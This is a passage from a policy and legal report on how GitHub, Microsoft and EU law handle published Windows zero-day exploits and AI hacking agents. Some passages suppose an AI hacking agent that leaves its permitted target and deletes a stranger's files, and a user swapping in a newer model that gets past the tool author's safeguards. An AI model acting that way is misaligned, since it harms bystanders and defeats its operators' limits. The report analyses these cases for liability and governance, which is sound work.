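GitHub published draft rules in late April and invited anyone to comment. Tenable called a revised draft a good start but urged Microsoft to drop any wording that let GitHub restrict dual-use content. According to GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, the final version, released in June, explicitly permitted dual-use research because people could have read the earlier wording as hostile. It also defined the harm GitHub wanted to prevent and added a right of appeal. GitHub kept the power to restrict dual-use content, so Tenable got only part of what it wanted. The title of ITPro's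 article, *GitHub to prohibit code that's used in active attacks*, is much harsher than the rules.

### The current rules

GitHub's current policy begins by banning anyone from using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example to deliver malicious programs or run the servers that control infected machines. Technical harm means downtime, denial of service, physical damage, data loss or resource consumption. GitHub usually enforces the ban against ordinary criminals. IBM's *3,000 "ghost accounts" on GitHub spreading malware* describes one case, in which GitHub disabled a ring of fake accounts.

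The definition ends with a clumsy phrase, "with no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring", which most likely protects a project that had an honest use before somebody abused it. It is also unclear whether copying someone's files counts as data loss. Security staff often use the term for leaks, but on a narrow reading the ARTEX attacks that exposed South Korean bank customers' details caused no technical harm.

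GitHub permits dual-use content, including research into malware and exploits, and assumes that people post it with good intentions. So when someone complains about a project, they have to show that something is wrong with it, and the author doesn't have to justify it.

Under this narrow exception, GitHub may restrict a specific copy of the content in "rare cases of very widespread abuse" to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses GitHub as a delivery network. In this common method, criminals get a small program onto a victim's computer, and that program downloads the rest of the malware from a site that office firewalls trust, such as GitHub. Attacks that used the same code without fetching it from GitHub wouldn't be enough, however many there were.

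GitHub normally restricts content by putting it behind a login, so malware can't download it automatically but people can still sign in to study it. Disabling access or removing the content is a last resort for cases where a login wall isn't possible, such as a gist, a simple page for sharing a piece of code. Jang's exploit was a gist, so this clause looks like a response to its removal in 2021. Restrictions should be temporary where feasible, and GitHub tries to contact the owner, who can appeal. GitHub says it doesn't aim to permanently purge any particular dual-use content or copies of it.

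GitHub recommends, but does not require, that people who publish potentially harmful research describe the danger on the project's front page or in the code, and leave a contact address in a file called SECURITY.md so that others can complain to them directly. The rules do not depend on whether the maker of a flawed product had any warning or has released a fix, so under the rules as written, someone can post a zero-day exploit without breaking any of them.

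GitHub is stricter with npm, its registry of ready-made JavaScript packages, which it regards as a place for installing and running code, "and not for research". A developer who installs one package often pulls in dozens of others without looking at them, and some run code as they install. An author who put a harmful package on npm couldn't expect the benefit of the doubt that GitHub would give to source code on its main site.

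### Six Windows exploits in six weeks

Someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse posted a working exploit called BlueHammer on GitHub on 2 April 2026, before Microsoft had a fix. Five more appeared by 13 May. Three of the six attack Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Another, YellowKey, bypasses the encryption that protects data on a stolen laptop. Most of the exploits help an intruder who already has an ordinary account take full control of the machine. YellowKey requires physical access to the laptop, and none of the six lets an outsider break in over the internet.

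Criminals used these exploits. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* lists BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend as used in real attacks, and Sophos (2026) also lists YellowKey.

GitHub closed the account around 23 May and gave no public reason. The researcher moved the six tools to GitLab, a competing code host, which suspended the new account on 26 May, according to Cybersecurity News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026). Notebookcheck (2026) reports that GitLab suspended the account for hosting weaponised zero-day code. The researcher also threatened Microsoft with a reckoning on 14 July, the date of its monthly patches, which most people took to mean more exploits. This threat came after GitHub's ban, so it can't have been the reason for it.

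In September the researcher gave his name as Abdelhamid Naceri. In *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, Kovacs (2026) identifies him as a former Microsoft Germany employee.

Whether Microsoft had a chance to fix the flaws first is still disputed. Microsoft says nobody gave it the details before publication. According to Simpson, the researcher says he had reported the flaws, with exploit code, beforehand. But Windows Central's *They will ruin my life* quotes a blog post in which the researcher wrote that he would normally go through "the process of begging them to fix a bug", which suggests that he skipped it this time.

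He also alleged that Microsoft had deleted the account he used for reporting flaws. Microsoft didn't address this directly, but said anyone could still submit reports through its public portal, whatever their history with the company. If Microsoft did delete his account, he could perhaps have opened another, though few people would do so for a company that had just shut them out.

In the spring, before Naceri had given his name, reporters guessed that he was acting because Microsoft had refused to pay him for his discoveries. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) summarises his own account, in which Microsoft dismissed him in September 2024 from the German team that handles flaws in its products. He says managers suspected him of sharing information about a flaw with outsiders but never told him which flaw or which outsiders. He turned down a final offer of €55,000 plus a year's salary, went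 to a labour court in Cologne, and lost almost completely after spending more than $200,000. He called the exploits a protest and said that they were "never about the bounties". Nearly all of this is his word alone, and Microsoft had not answered it in public by mid-September.

If Naceri is right about his motive, he was not mainly trying to force Microsoft to fix its software, but the flaws were real. Sophos reports that Microsoft connected MiniPlasma to a flaw that a Project Zero researcher had reported in the approved way and that Microsoft had supposedly fixed in December 2020. Customers had been relying on a faulty fix for more than five years.

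### The Digital Crimes Unit

On 27 May Microsoft published a statement about the six exploits, *A shared responsibility* (2026). The company called releases of this kind "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings cases against cybercriminals, would keep pursuing attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity".

Many researchers read this as a threat to Naceri. Microsoft didn't name him and said the cases would be against criminals who attack its customers and people who help them. But two sentences earlier it had complained that these disclosures put exploit code "into the hands of bad actors", so it was reasonable to think he counted as a helper. The Next Web's headline, *Microsoft threatened a security researcher with criminal prosecution*, goes further than Microsoft's statement. Microsoft can't prosecute anyone, and under American law a person who makes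 a crime easier without meaning to help usually isn't guilty of it.

Katie Moussouris, who had persuaded Microsoft years earlier to drop the phrase "responsible disclosure" because it treated the company's interests as the moral default, said the first mistake was bringing it back. She called the mention of the crimes unit "over the top" and predicted that fewer people would report flaws to Microsoft. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who used to work there, pointed out that breaking a disclosure custom isn't illegal. He also recalled that Microsoft had hired SandboxEscaper, a researcher who had published exploits for its products in much the same way, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft feud escalates as researcher drops new Windows zero-day* (2026).

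Some researchers went beyond criticism. Naceri wrote that several had given him flaws they had found, and The Stack notes that they could have earned money from Microsoft for these. A few days later Ammar Askar published an exploit for Microsoft's code editor without reporting the flaw first. But according to The Record, he did this because of how Microsoft had treated his earlier reports, so he might have done it even without the statement.

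By 9 June Microsoft had backed down. It admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had fallen short. It said it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", and that it would work with the police when someone broke the law and caused real harm to customers. Simpson thinks Microsoft should have drawn this line from the start. Microsoft didn't specify whether it counts publishing an exploit out of anger as research if criminals then use it, so that case is still open to argument.

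### Whether GitHub kept to its rules

GitHub adopted its current rules after removing Jang's code, so it is only fair to ask whether they would have allowed the removal.

| Condition in the rules | Jang's Exchange code, 2021 | Naceri's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very widespread abuse of the content | Mass attacks, but they began before he posted it | Attackers used at least four of the six tools, on an unknown scale |
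| An ongoing attack that uses GitHub to deliver the code | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Action against the specific content | Yes, one gist | No, the whole account |
| Login wall before removal | Not possible for a gist | Possible, but GitHub closed the account |
| Contact with the owner | GitHub explained itself to the press | No public explanation |

The 2021 removal looks defensible as policy, since tens of thousands of servers were exposed and the code needed only small repairs. But the removal fits GitHub's later rules badly, because the attackers in the news weren't relying on Jang's code or on GitHub. Under those rules, GitHub would have had to argue that new attackers were about to start using the code.

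The closure in 2026 is harder to reconcile with GitHub's rules, because a login wall around the six projects would have left defenders with access. GitHub may have had evidence that it didn't publish, such as malware downloading Naceri's files directly from his pages, or it may have relied on another of its rules. It gave no reason, so nobody outside the company can check.

GitHub's later behaviour makes the May closure harder to explain. On 9 June Naceri announced a new account, MSNightmare, and an exploit for another flaw in Defender. CSO Online reports that he posted the exploit on GitHub, but Windows Report's *RoguePlanet Zero-Day Grants SYSTEM Privileges on Fully Patched Windows 11 Systems* reports that he hosted it on his own server. In November he published another Windows exploit, SignDrop, and Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights*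 (2026) links to it on GitHub under the new account. Microsoft had no evidence of attacks with SignDrop, which could explain the gentler treatment. But if GitHub had closed the old account only because it hosted zero-day code, it should have closed the new one too. The old account may therefore have broken some other rule, or GitHub may have decided that the protests were doing more harm than the exploits.

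### Microsoft as owner and target

Beaumont called Microsoft "the biggest distributor of zero days, via Github". Microsoft sells the products these exploits attack and, through GitHub, decides which exploits stay up. GitHub's chief executive resigned in August 2025, and Microsoft moved GitHub into one of its own divisions without replacing him. GitHub's rules on exploits don't mention conflicts of interest, and appeals go to GitHub itself.

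The evidence that Microsoft abuses this position is weak. GitLab, which Microsoft doesn't own, suspended Naceri three days after GitHub did. Beaumont replies that GitLab is a Microsoft partner, but a partner has less reason than Microsoft to protect Windows. GitHub has also hosted Mimikatz, which steals Windows passwords, for more than a decade.

GitHub's handling of Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging library that Microsoft didn't own, is a useful comparison. In December 2021 attackers around the world exploited the flaw while working exploit code was available on GitHub, and GitHub left several copies online. This supports Kennedy's suspicion that Microsoft protects its own products first, but only weakly, because Microsoft's game Minecraft also used the library. GitHub also had new rules by then and may simply have been following them.

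Some complaints suggest careless automation more than self-interest. Extencil (2026), in *surviving GITHUB, MICROSOFT, and ANATEL repression without a cent*, alleges that in early June GitHub suspended many accounts with some link to hacking. Extencil lost access on 8 June, moments after copying a well-known collection of security techniques, and concluded that no human could have reviewed the case so quickly. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that GitHub was targeting hackers. In a reply that Extencil quotes, GitHub's support staff blamed a campaign of account hijacking, and thieves had recently copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal projects. Indicator reports that the account of Roelof Temmingh, who created a well-known investigation tool, similarly vanished from public view while he was adding links to a list of research resources.

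A conflict of interest matters even if Microsoft has never acted on it. Naceri's supporters could not tell whether the decision was fair or vindictive, and GitHub could have helped by publishing a one-sentence explanation or letting an outsider review the appeal.

### After the code has been copied

GitHub users can make their own copy of a project, called a fork, with one click. An early snapshot of the profile of Nightmare-Eclipse (2026), taken when it held only three projects, shows 456 forks of BlueHammer, 64 of RedSun and 18 of UnDefend. RH-ISAC's *BlueHammer Windows Local Privilege Escalation Zero-Day Publicly Released* (2026), a warning to retailers and hotels, describes a separate GitHub project in which someone else had rebuilt BlueHammer. It included full instructions and ready-to-run files, which are easier for an unskilled attacker to use than Naceri's original. When Naceri came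 back in June, he wrote of his code, "Once it's public, you can't remove it."

He was right about skilled attackers, who had plenty of time because BlueHammer was online for about 51 days before GitHub acted. By then, closing the account could only have slowed down people who hadn't yet looked. GitHub removed Jang's code within hours, which was much more likely to help, but within days another researcher had published a version that was easier to use.

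Removing exploit code late can still help. Many attackers use whatever is easiest to find, so each day before they find another copy helps the owners of unpatched machines. Removal also breaks malware that has the original address written into it. But it takes the code away from defenders too, so a login wall is usually better, since it stops the automatic downloads and delays an honest analyst by only a minute.

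The balance is a little different for an AI hacking agent because it needs upkeep as models, prices and defences change, whereas a working exploit needs no update until the maker patches the flaw. Taking down the agent's main project would cut its users off from the author's updates, and existing copies would slowly become less useful. But removal works only if nobody else takes over, and somebody usually does with a popular agent, as the sellers of ARTEX PRO did.

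### Has GitHub removed an AI hacking agent?

There is no published case of GitHub deciding on its own to remove an AI hacking agent. CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX were withdrawn by their publishers, and GitHub was still hosting other people's copies of ARTEX in November.

GitHub's rules largely explain this. Abuse of ARTEX is widespread, but an attacker downloads the agent once, runs it on their own server, and doesn't need GitHub again. The victims' machines never fetch the agent, so GitHub isn't delivering an attack in the sense the exception requires. Every developer of such an agent can also point to authorised testing as an honest use that existed before the abuse.

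GitHub wrote the rules in 2021 with exploits and malware in mind, when no agent could run an intrusion by itself. It could extend the exception to tools that attackers are using on a large scale, wherever those tools run, but that would also cover Metasploit and many of the other tools security professionals use. A narrower change would leave the source code public, put the most abused agents behind a login, and record who downloads them. Criminals would use false or stolen accounts, but investigators would have something to start from, and they have very little now.

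### What European law requires of a host

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to hosts of all sizes since February 2024, with lighter duties for small firms. It covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the host is based. The Act limits a host's liability for what users post and regulates how the host makes decisions about that content, but it doesn't specify which code GitHub must accept.

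A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it does know. It has no general duty to search for such content. Anyone can send it a notice, but the notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a hacking agent would rarely meet this test. Under the EU's rule on hacking tools, the agent is unlawful only if its supplier intends people to commit crimes with it, and a host can't tell that from the code. So GitHub can leave most agents online without losing its protection from liability.

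When a host does remove something, Article 17 of the Act requires it to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, no later than when the restriction takes effect. The duty also covers reduced visibility and closed accounts, so a login wall probably counts too. The host must set out the facts it relied on, the law or contract term that the user broke, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. The support reply's phrase "an abundance of caution", which Extencil quotes, would not satisfy this. But Extencil writes from Brazil, where the Act doesn't apply.

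Larger platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not decide them by software alone. They must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Users can also take disputes to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body's decision isn't binding. This is close to the outside review that GitHub's own appeals lack. When platforms enforce their own terms, they must do so objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' freedom of expression. A host that treated exploits for its parent company's products more harshly than exploits for other products would have trouble meeting that standard.

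Whether Naceri could have used any of this depends on where he was in May 2026. He had been living in Germany and wanted to stay. If he was still in the EU, GitHub owed him a statement of reasons. It may have sent him one privately, because a host only has to inform the user.

In the invented case, the dental clinic might ask GitHub to take down the volunteer's agent. If the clinic was in the EU, GitHub would have to consider the notice and tell the clinic its decision. It would probably refuse, because one attack isn't very widespread abuse, the agent has an honest purpose, and the volunteer broke no EU criminal rule. If the criminal had posted the patients' records on GitHub, GitHub would have to remove them quickly or risk liability, because stolen medical records are obviously illegal.

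The volunteer's notice about permission already does part of what GitHub recommends. If the volunteer had also added a contact file, the clinic could have written to them directly, though the volunteer could do no more than withdraw the project, as Autumn-27 did. If GitHub removed the agent anyway, an EU volunteer could demand reasons and appeal, while a volunteer in Ohio would have only GitHub's own appeals process.

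GitHub cannot use these rules to stop the company that sells the hosted version, because the company runs the agent on its own servers. If GitHub deleted the project, the company would lose only the volunteer's future updates. Removal would not help the family next door either, because it would not bring back the photographs.

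## The EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability offers something to the family whose photographs the agent deleted, unlike criminal law, export licensing and GitHub's rules. It is a form of strict liability, under which the manufacturer of a defective product pays for certain kinds of damage. The EU has had such rules since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, makes clear that it does.

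A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own law. The Product Liability Directive opens with 64 numbered paragraphs, called recitals, that explain its articles. Only the articles are binding, but courts use the recitals to interpret them, and much of what matters for hacking tools appears only in the recitals.

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still cover products that reached the market before that date, so, read literally, neither set covers a product first sold on 9 December. Germany's bill to implement the Directive, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), avoids this gap by applying the old law only up to 8 December.

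Strix, Shannon and most of the other well-known agents came out earlier. An old product counts as new if its maker substantially modifies it, which can happen through a software update. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new danger or increases an existing one. Moving an agent to a much stronger model would probably increase the danger. But a maker that had predicted better models in its risk assessment could argue that it foresaw the change and that the agent therefore still falls under the old rules.

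### Which software is a product

Under recital 13, software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or the seller's servers, so the directive covers hosted agents as fully as downloaded ones. American export control, by contrast, mostly affects private copies. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on someone else's software. A security firm that builds an agent only for its own staff is also a manufacturer, and the rules apply once it first uses the agent commercially in the EU.

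The same recital excludes information, such as the text of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". A broad reading would exempt most free agents, because developers usually publish them as source code that a computer can run almost directly. The German bill repeats the phrase without explaining it.

A narrower reading makes more sense. The recital also notes that software can cause damage "through its execution", so the likely distinction is between code that people read and code that they run. An exploit printed in an article to explain a flaw is information, while a project with an installer and a start command is software, even if all its files are readable text. On the broad reading, a company could escape the Directive by selling its product as source code, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted.

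### When free software is commercial

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone run, copy, study, change and distribute it. Uploading such software to an open repository like GitHub, or contributing to it, doesn't by itself put it on the market.

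Supplying software is commercial if the publisher charges a price. It is also commercial if the publisher receives personal data in exchange, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. This exception would not cover an agent that sends its author usage statistics linked to named users so that the author can decide which features to add.

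A volunteer who checked users' identities to keep criminals away would be using personal data to prevent misuse, which isn't obviously the same as improving the software's own security. A court could read the recital generously, or hold that users don't give their names in exchange for the software. The wording still leaves a small risk for cautious authors that careless ones avoid. Export law similarly exempts published code but not code that its author shares selectively.

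A similar problem arises if an author writes the rule about permission into the licence. A licence that forbids attacks on other people's systems restricts the purposes for which people can run the software, so the agent might no longer count as free and open-source. This would probably not matter to a volunteer, because a product is placed on the market only through commercial activity, and a manufacturer who proves that it never placed the product on the market is not liable.

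Companies that give software away are more exposed to liability, because a product can be commercial even if it is free. One example in Recital 26 is a product that a company supplies as part of a sponsoring campaign. Keygraph's free edition of Shannon looks commercial because it introduces people to a paid edition, even though anyone may copy the code. Januschewsky, an Austrian business owner who is about to release an app, also considers free tools on a company's website commercial in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but isn't certain.

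CyberStrikeAI's commercial status could change without any change to its code. As one developer's free project, it was probably non-commercial. A court could well have treated its two months under ThreatBook, which sells security products, as commercial supply, but that period ended before the new rules began.

Under recital 15, a company that builds free code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, but the code's author is not. Anyone who substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's agreement and supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. The sellers of ARTEX PRO alone would therefore be liable if they sold it in the EU under the new rules, while a hobbyist who kept a free copy online would be exempt.

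### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim, and a bystander has the same rights as a buyer. Article 6 limits claims to death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

| Loss after a break-in | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Private photographs with no other copy | Yes |
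| Private photographs that the owner can restore from a free backup | Usually not, since there is no financial loss |
| A laptop for both home and work, physically ruined | Yes |
| Files for both home and work, deleted | No |
| A company's files, equipment or lost income | No |
| Personal records that an intruder copied | No, but data protection law may apply |
| A medically recognised psychological illness caused by the break-in | Yes, as personal injury |

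The table's difference between laptops and files comes from recital 22, which excludes files with any professional use because legislators feared too many lawsuits.

A hacked company can't claim compensation under the Directive for three reasons. It isn't a natural person, its data is professional, and its lost income is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't follow from injury or from damage to property or data that the Directive protects. A self-employed dentist is a natural person but still can't claim for professional data or pure economic loss.

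Excluding companies makes sense when they have bought the product, because they can negotiate a contract and insure themselves, but less sense when a stranger attacks them with it. A small clinic has no contract with the tool's publisher and may be no better able to absorb the loss than a household. Most known victims of AI hacking agents are organisations, so the Directive would do little for them even if every publisher were commercial.

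The Directive would also do little for most people whose details intruders steal, because Recital 20 distinguishes destroying data from leaking it. If the ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks had happened in Europe, the people whose details they exposed would have had to rely on data protection law, which mainly concerns whoever held the records rather than whoever made the hacking tool.

Where the Directive applies, it is more generous to victims than the old rules. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, and states may no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury. Insurers who have paid a victim can take over the claim, and the firm expects consumer groups and litigation funders to bring more cases. This could matter if one faulty update made an agent delete files in hundreds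 of homes, because each household's loss might be too small to justify a lawsuit.

### Can a tool that works be defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect, so danger alone doesn't make it defective. Courts judge defectiveness by what the public at large may expect, and they must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it.

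Suppose a company sells an AI hacking agent to a criminal, who uses it to break into someone's home computer and wipe it, and the agent works without malfunctioning.

The publisher's best argument comes from recital 46, which describes reasonably foreseeable use. This covers intended and ordinary uses, as well as uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A break-in is predictable but not lawful. Recital 31 does extend foreseeable use to some misuse, but only misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children, and a break-in is very different from both. On this view, a hacking agent isn't defective merely because someone can use it to break in, just as a crowbar isn't.

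The victim can reply that Article 7's list of circumstances is open and that recital 46 mainly concerns a rule of evidence. The victim can also point out that manufacturers are expected to plan for crime under other parts of the Directive. A security flaw can make a product defective, and under Article 13 the manufacturer remains fully liable even if the damage also needed a criminal to exploit the flaw. The public entitled to safety includes people who will never buy a hacking agent but may be attacked with one. They could reasonably expect a company that sells such an agent to check who owns the target, especially once competitors do so.

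The publisher has the better argument. A flawed lock is defective because people buy locks to keep criminals out, but a hacking tool is more like a crowbar, which nobody buys for that purpose. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, which also weakens the comparison with competitors. If courts accepted the victim's argument in full, it would be hard to explain why the makers of kitchen knives and ordinary remote access software were not liable too. Nobody has tested the point in court, and a judge might see an agent that carries out the whole attack for an unskilled criminal as something new.

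A publisher who advertises safeguards takes on more risk. If a company promises that its agent attacks only verified targets, the promise is part of how it presents the product, and the public may rely on it. Article 7 also requires courts to consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage has failed to do so, which could apply to a filter that another firm sells to block misuse. Companies have a slight incentive not to describe their safeguards, because promising nothing creates fewer expectations. They can't rely on silence, however, because courts also consider the product's design.

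The arguments are different when the user is honest but the agent goes wrong. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour is liable for harm that behaviour causes, even if the product doesn't malfunction in the ordinary sense. An AI hacking agent is clearly such a product. The German bill's explanatory notes treat the capacity for unexpected behaviour as only one factor in deciding whether a product is defective. Only the directive's articles are binding, so a German court could take either view, but an agent that leaves its permitted target would probably be defective under both.

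Honest mistakes by users are an intermediate case. If a tired employee mistypes one digit of an address and the agent attacks a stranger's system, the agent has followed its instructions. But the mistake resembles recital 31's example of an inattentive machine operator, and a simple check could have caught it. A commercial agent that accepts any address without asking for proof of ownership is therefore more likely to be defective when a user mistypes the address than when a user lies.

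Under recital 31, a manufacturer can't make an otherwise defective product safe by adding a warning. A notice telling users to attack only their own systems may help show the product's intended purpose, but it doesn't make up for an agent that exceeds the limits its user has set.

### Proving it

In principle, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. That would be nearly impossible for a household facing an AI company, so the Directive eases the burden in several ways.

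Someone who has made a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. For a hosted agent, that evidence would be the logs of the model's outputs and the commands it ran. If the company fails to hand it over, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction.

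Once the claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, that the defect is a likely cause, or both. According to Recital 48, the claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The company can rebut each of these presumptions with its own evidence.

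An agent that leaves its target and deletes a stranger's files looks like an obvious malfunction, but the company could answer that the customer's instructions were ambiguous. How much the presumption helps may depend on the country. According to Jones Day, Sweden's draft seems to allow the presumption even when the parties dispute whether there was a malfunction. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Sweden and Finland have also dropped "excessive" from the rule about difficulty, which makes that rule easier to use.

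The German government expects about 1,000 disclosure orders a year and assumes that each will take a company 40 minutes. That may be right for a simple product such as a toaster, but reconstructing what an autonomous agent did over several hours, and why, would take much longer. A company that kept no logs could not do it. A company with full logs can better rebut a claim, but it will lose more clearly if the logs show that the agent went wrong.

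### Disclaimers, updates and new models

Under Article 15, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Many open-source licences, including Shannon's and Strix's, disclaim liability for damage. If a court decides that a company supplied the software commercially, the disclaimer does not affect a victim's claim under the Directive. A company that offers its tool as a hosted service cannot use its terms of service to avoid such a claim either, but the terms can require business customers to reimburse it.

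Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They can't if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing security update that was still within their control. Control includes the ability to send out updates, so the maker of a downloaded agent that updates itself remains responsible for it long after the sale.

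A hosted agent never leaves the company's control. According to the notes to the German bill, the court judges such a product by the safety standard that applied when the damage happened. A company that launches an agent in 2027 and barely changes it will have to meet the expectations of 2030 if the agent causes an accident that year.

Manufacturers can also plead the development risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Finland doesn't intend to allow it, while Germany and Sweden keep it. It would rarely help the maker of a hacking agent that strays, because researchers have already described that risk in print.

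Happe and colleagues imagine a user who swaps in a newer model that gets past the tool author's safeguards. Recital 18 protects a manufacturer who merely makes it possible to connect other software or recommends certain brands, so Keygraph's recommendation of Anthropic's models doesn't make it responsible for a model that the user connects. But Article 7 also requires courts to consider how other products can be expected to affect the agent. An agent can't run without a model, and models keep improving, so a commercial maker would struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected a stronger one.

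If the agent's maker is the one who connects the model, it is liable for the whole product, including the model. The model's developer is jointly liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective, unless it proves that the fault lay in the agent's design. A very small software company that supplies a component can ask the company using the component to waive its right to recover compensation from the supplier, but the victim may still sue either company for the full amount.

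### The Cyber Resilience Act

The obligation to provide updates comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, not the Directive. The Act is a 2024 EU regulation on the security of software and connected devices, so it applies directly, without national laws to carry it out. From 11 December 2027, when most of its duties begin, manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of their products, ship them without known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates for at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

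Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report product flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report later, as Mittelstand Cafe's *Aktiv ausgenutzte Schwachstellen* (2026) explains. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security.

Under the Act, the maker of a hacking agent has to report a flaw in the agent, but not criminals' use of it against other people. The maker of a commercial agent would have to send a warning within a day if someone broke into the agent's exposed control panels through a bug, but would not have to report that someone had used the agent to rob a bank's customers. The authorities would learn much more about misuse if the duty covered known attacks carried out with a product, but that would be a different kind of law and hard to confine to hacking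 tools.

Most of the Act's security requirements protect the product's user, but one that is more useful to bystanders requires products to minimise their harmful effect on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. A penetration testing agent inevitably affects other systems, so "minimise" can only mean avoiding unnecessary disruption, and limiting the agent's targets is an obvious way to do that. Another requirement is that products record relevant internal activity, though users may opt out. From December 2027, a court could presume that a product is defective under the Directive if it breaks such a requirement and the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

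Like the Directive, the Act excludes free software that its author doesn't use to make money. Its preamble goes into more detail, explaining that donations don't make a project commercial if the author isn't seeking a profit, but paid technical support can if it brings in more than it costs to provide. National courts may well use these distinctions when they apply the Directive.

The Act also creates the role of open-source software steward, an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. Stewards must have a documented security policy, co-operate with the authorities and, to the extent that they take part in development, report flaws that attackers are using. The authorities can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but they cannot fine stewards. A lone volunteer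 isn't a steward, because only a legal person, such as a company or foundation, can be one. A foundation that adopted the volunteer's agent would be a steward if businesses were meant to use the agent.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the hosted company. The Act applies to products and to remote processing that a product needs to work. It probably does not cover a service that customers use only through a web browser, even though the Directive counts the same service as a product. If the company gave its customers a small program to install on their networks, both laws would probably apply.

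### The law that never arrived

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new Product Liability Directive. The proposal was meant to help people who sue over AI under national fault-based rules, which require the victim to show carelessness or intent. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

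The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Companies as well as individuals could have used it, so its withdrawal is a particular loss for hacked businesses.

The proposed AI Liability Directive might not have helped victims of hacking tools much. It would have created no new duty for the tools' publishers, and a victim would still have had to show that the publisher was at fault. Its disclosure rule depended on the EU's list of high-risk uses of AI, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing but has no entry for hacking tools. Its presumption about cause would have been more useful against a company whose agent went beyond its instructions than against an author whose agent a criminal had deliberately used in an attack.

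### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. Germany will meet this deadline. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Faegre Drinker described the earlier bill as aiming for a one-to-one copy of the Directive.

Sweden will be slightly late in implementing the directive. Its government sent parliament a bill, Regeringen's *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026), on 15 October. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), the responsible committee backed the bill in November. The vote is planned for 25 November, and the proposed start date is 1 January 2027.

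Austria is further behind. Its justice ministry's draft would replace the country's 1988 law, but public consultation ended only on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Januschewsky advises Austrian software makers to act as if the new rules already applied, because the Directive leaves the country little choice about their content.

In June, Hungary was the only EU state that had finished transposing the directive. Jones Day counted ten others with published drafts, while Faegre Drinker listed 13 that had made no significant progress. The firms disagree about Lithuania and Poland, which appear on both lists. Several of the 13 will probably miss the deadline.

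If a country is late in carrying out the Directive, a person there normally can't use it to sue a private company. A family in Vienna would therefore have to argue under Austria's 1988 law that software is a product, while a family in Munich wouldn't need to. Courts still have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a person who loses money because of the delay may be able to claim against the state.

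Even where the new laws are in force, they will differ between countries. The Directive forbids states to be stricter or more lenient unless it gives them a choice, so Sweden's and Finland's wording may lead to disputes about whether it goes further than the Directive allows. Until the EU's Court of Justice settles the question, claimants who can choose where to sue have a reason to prefer those countries.

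### The clinic's week and the family's photographs

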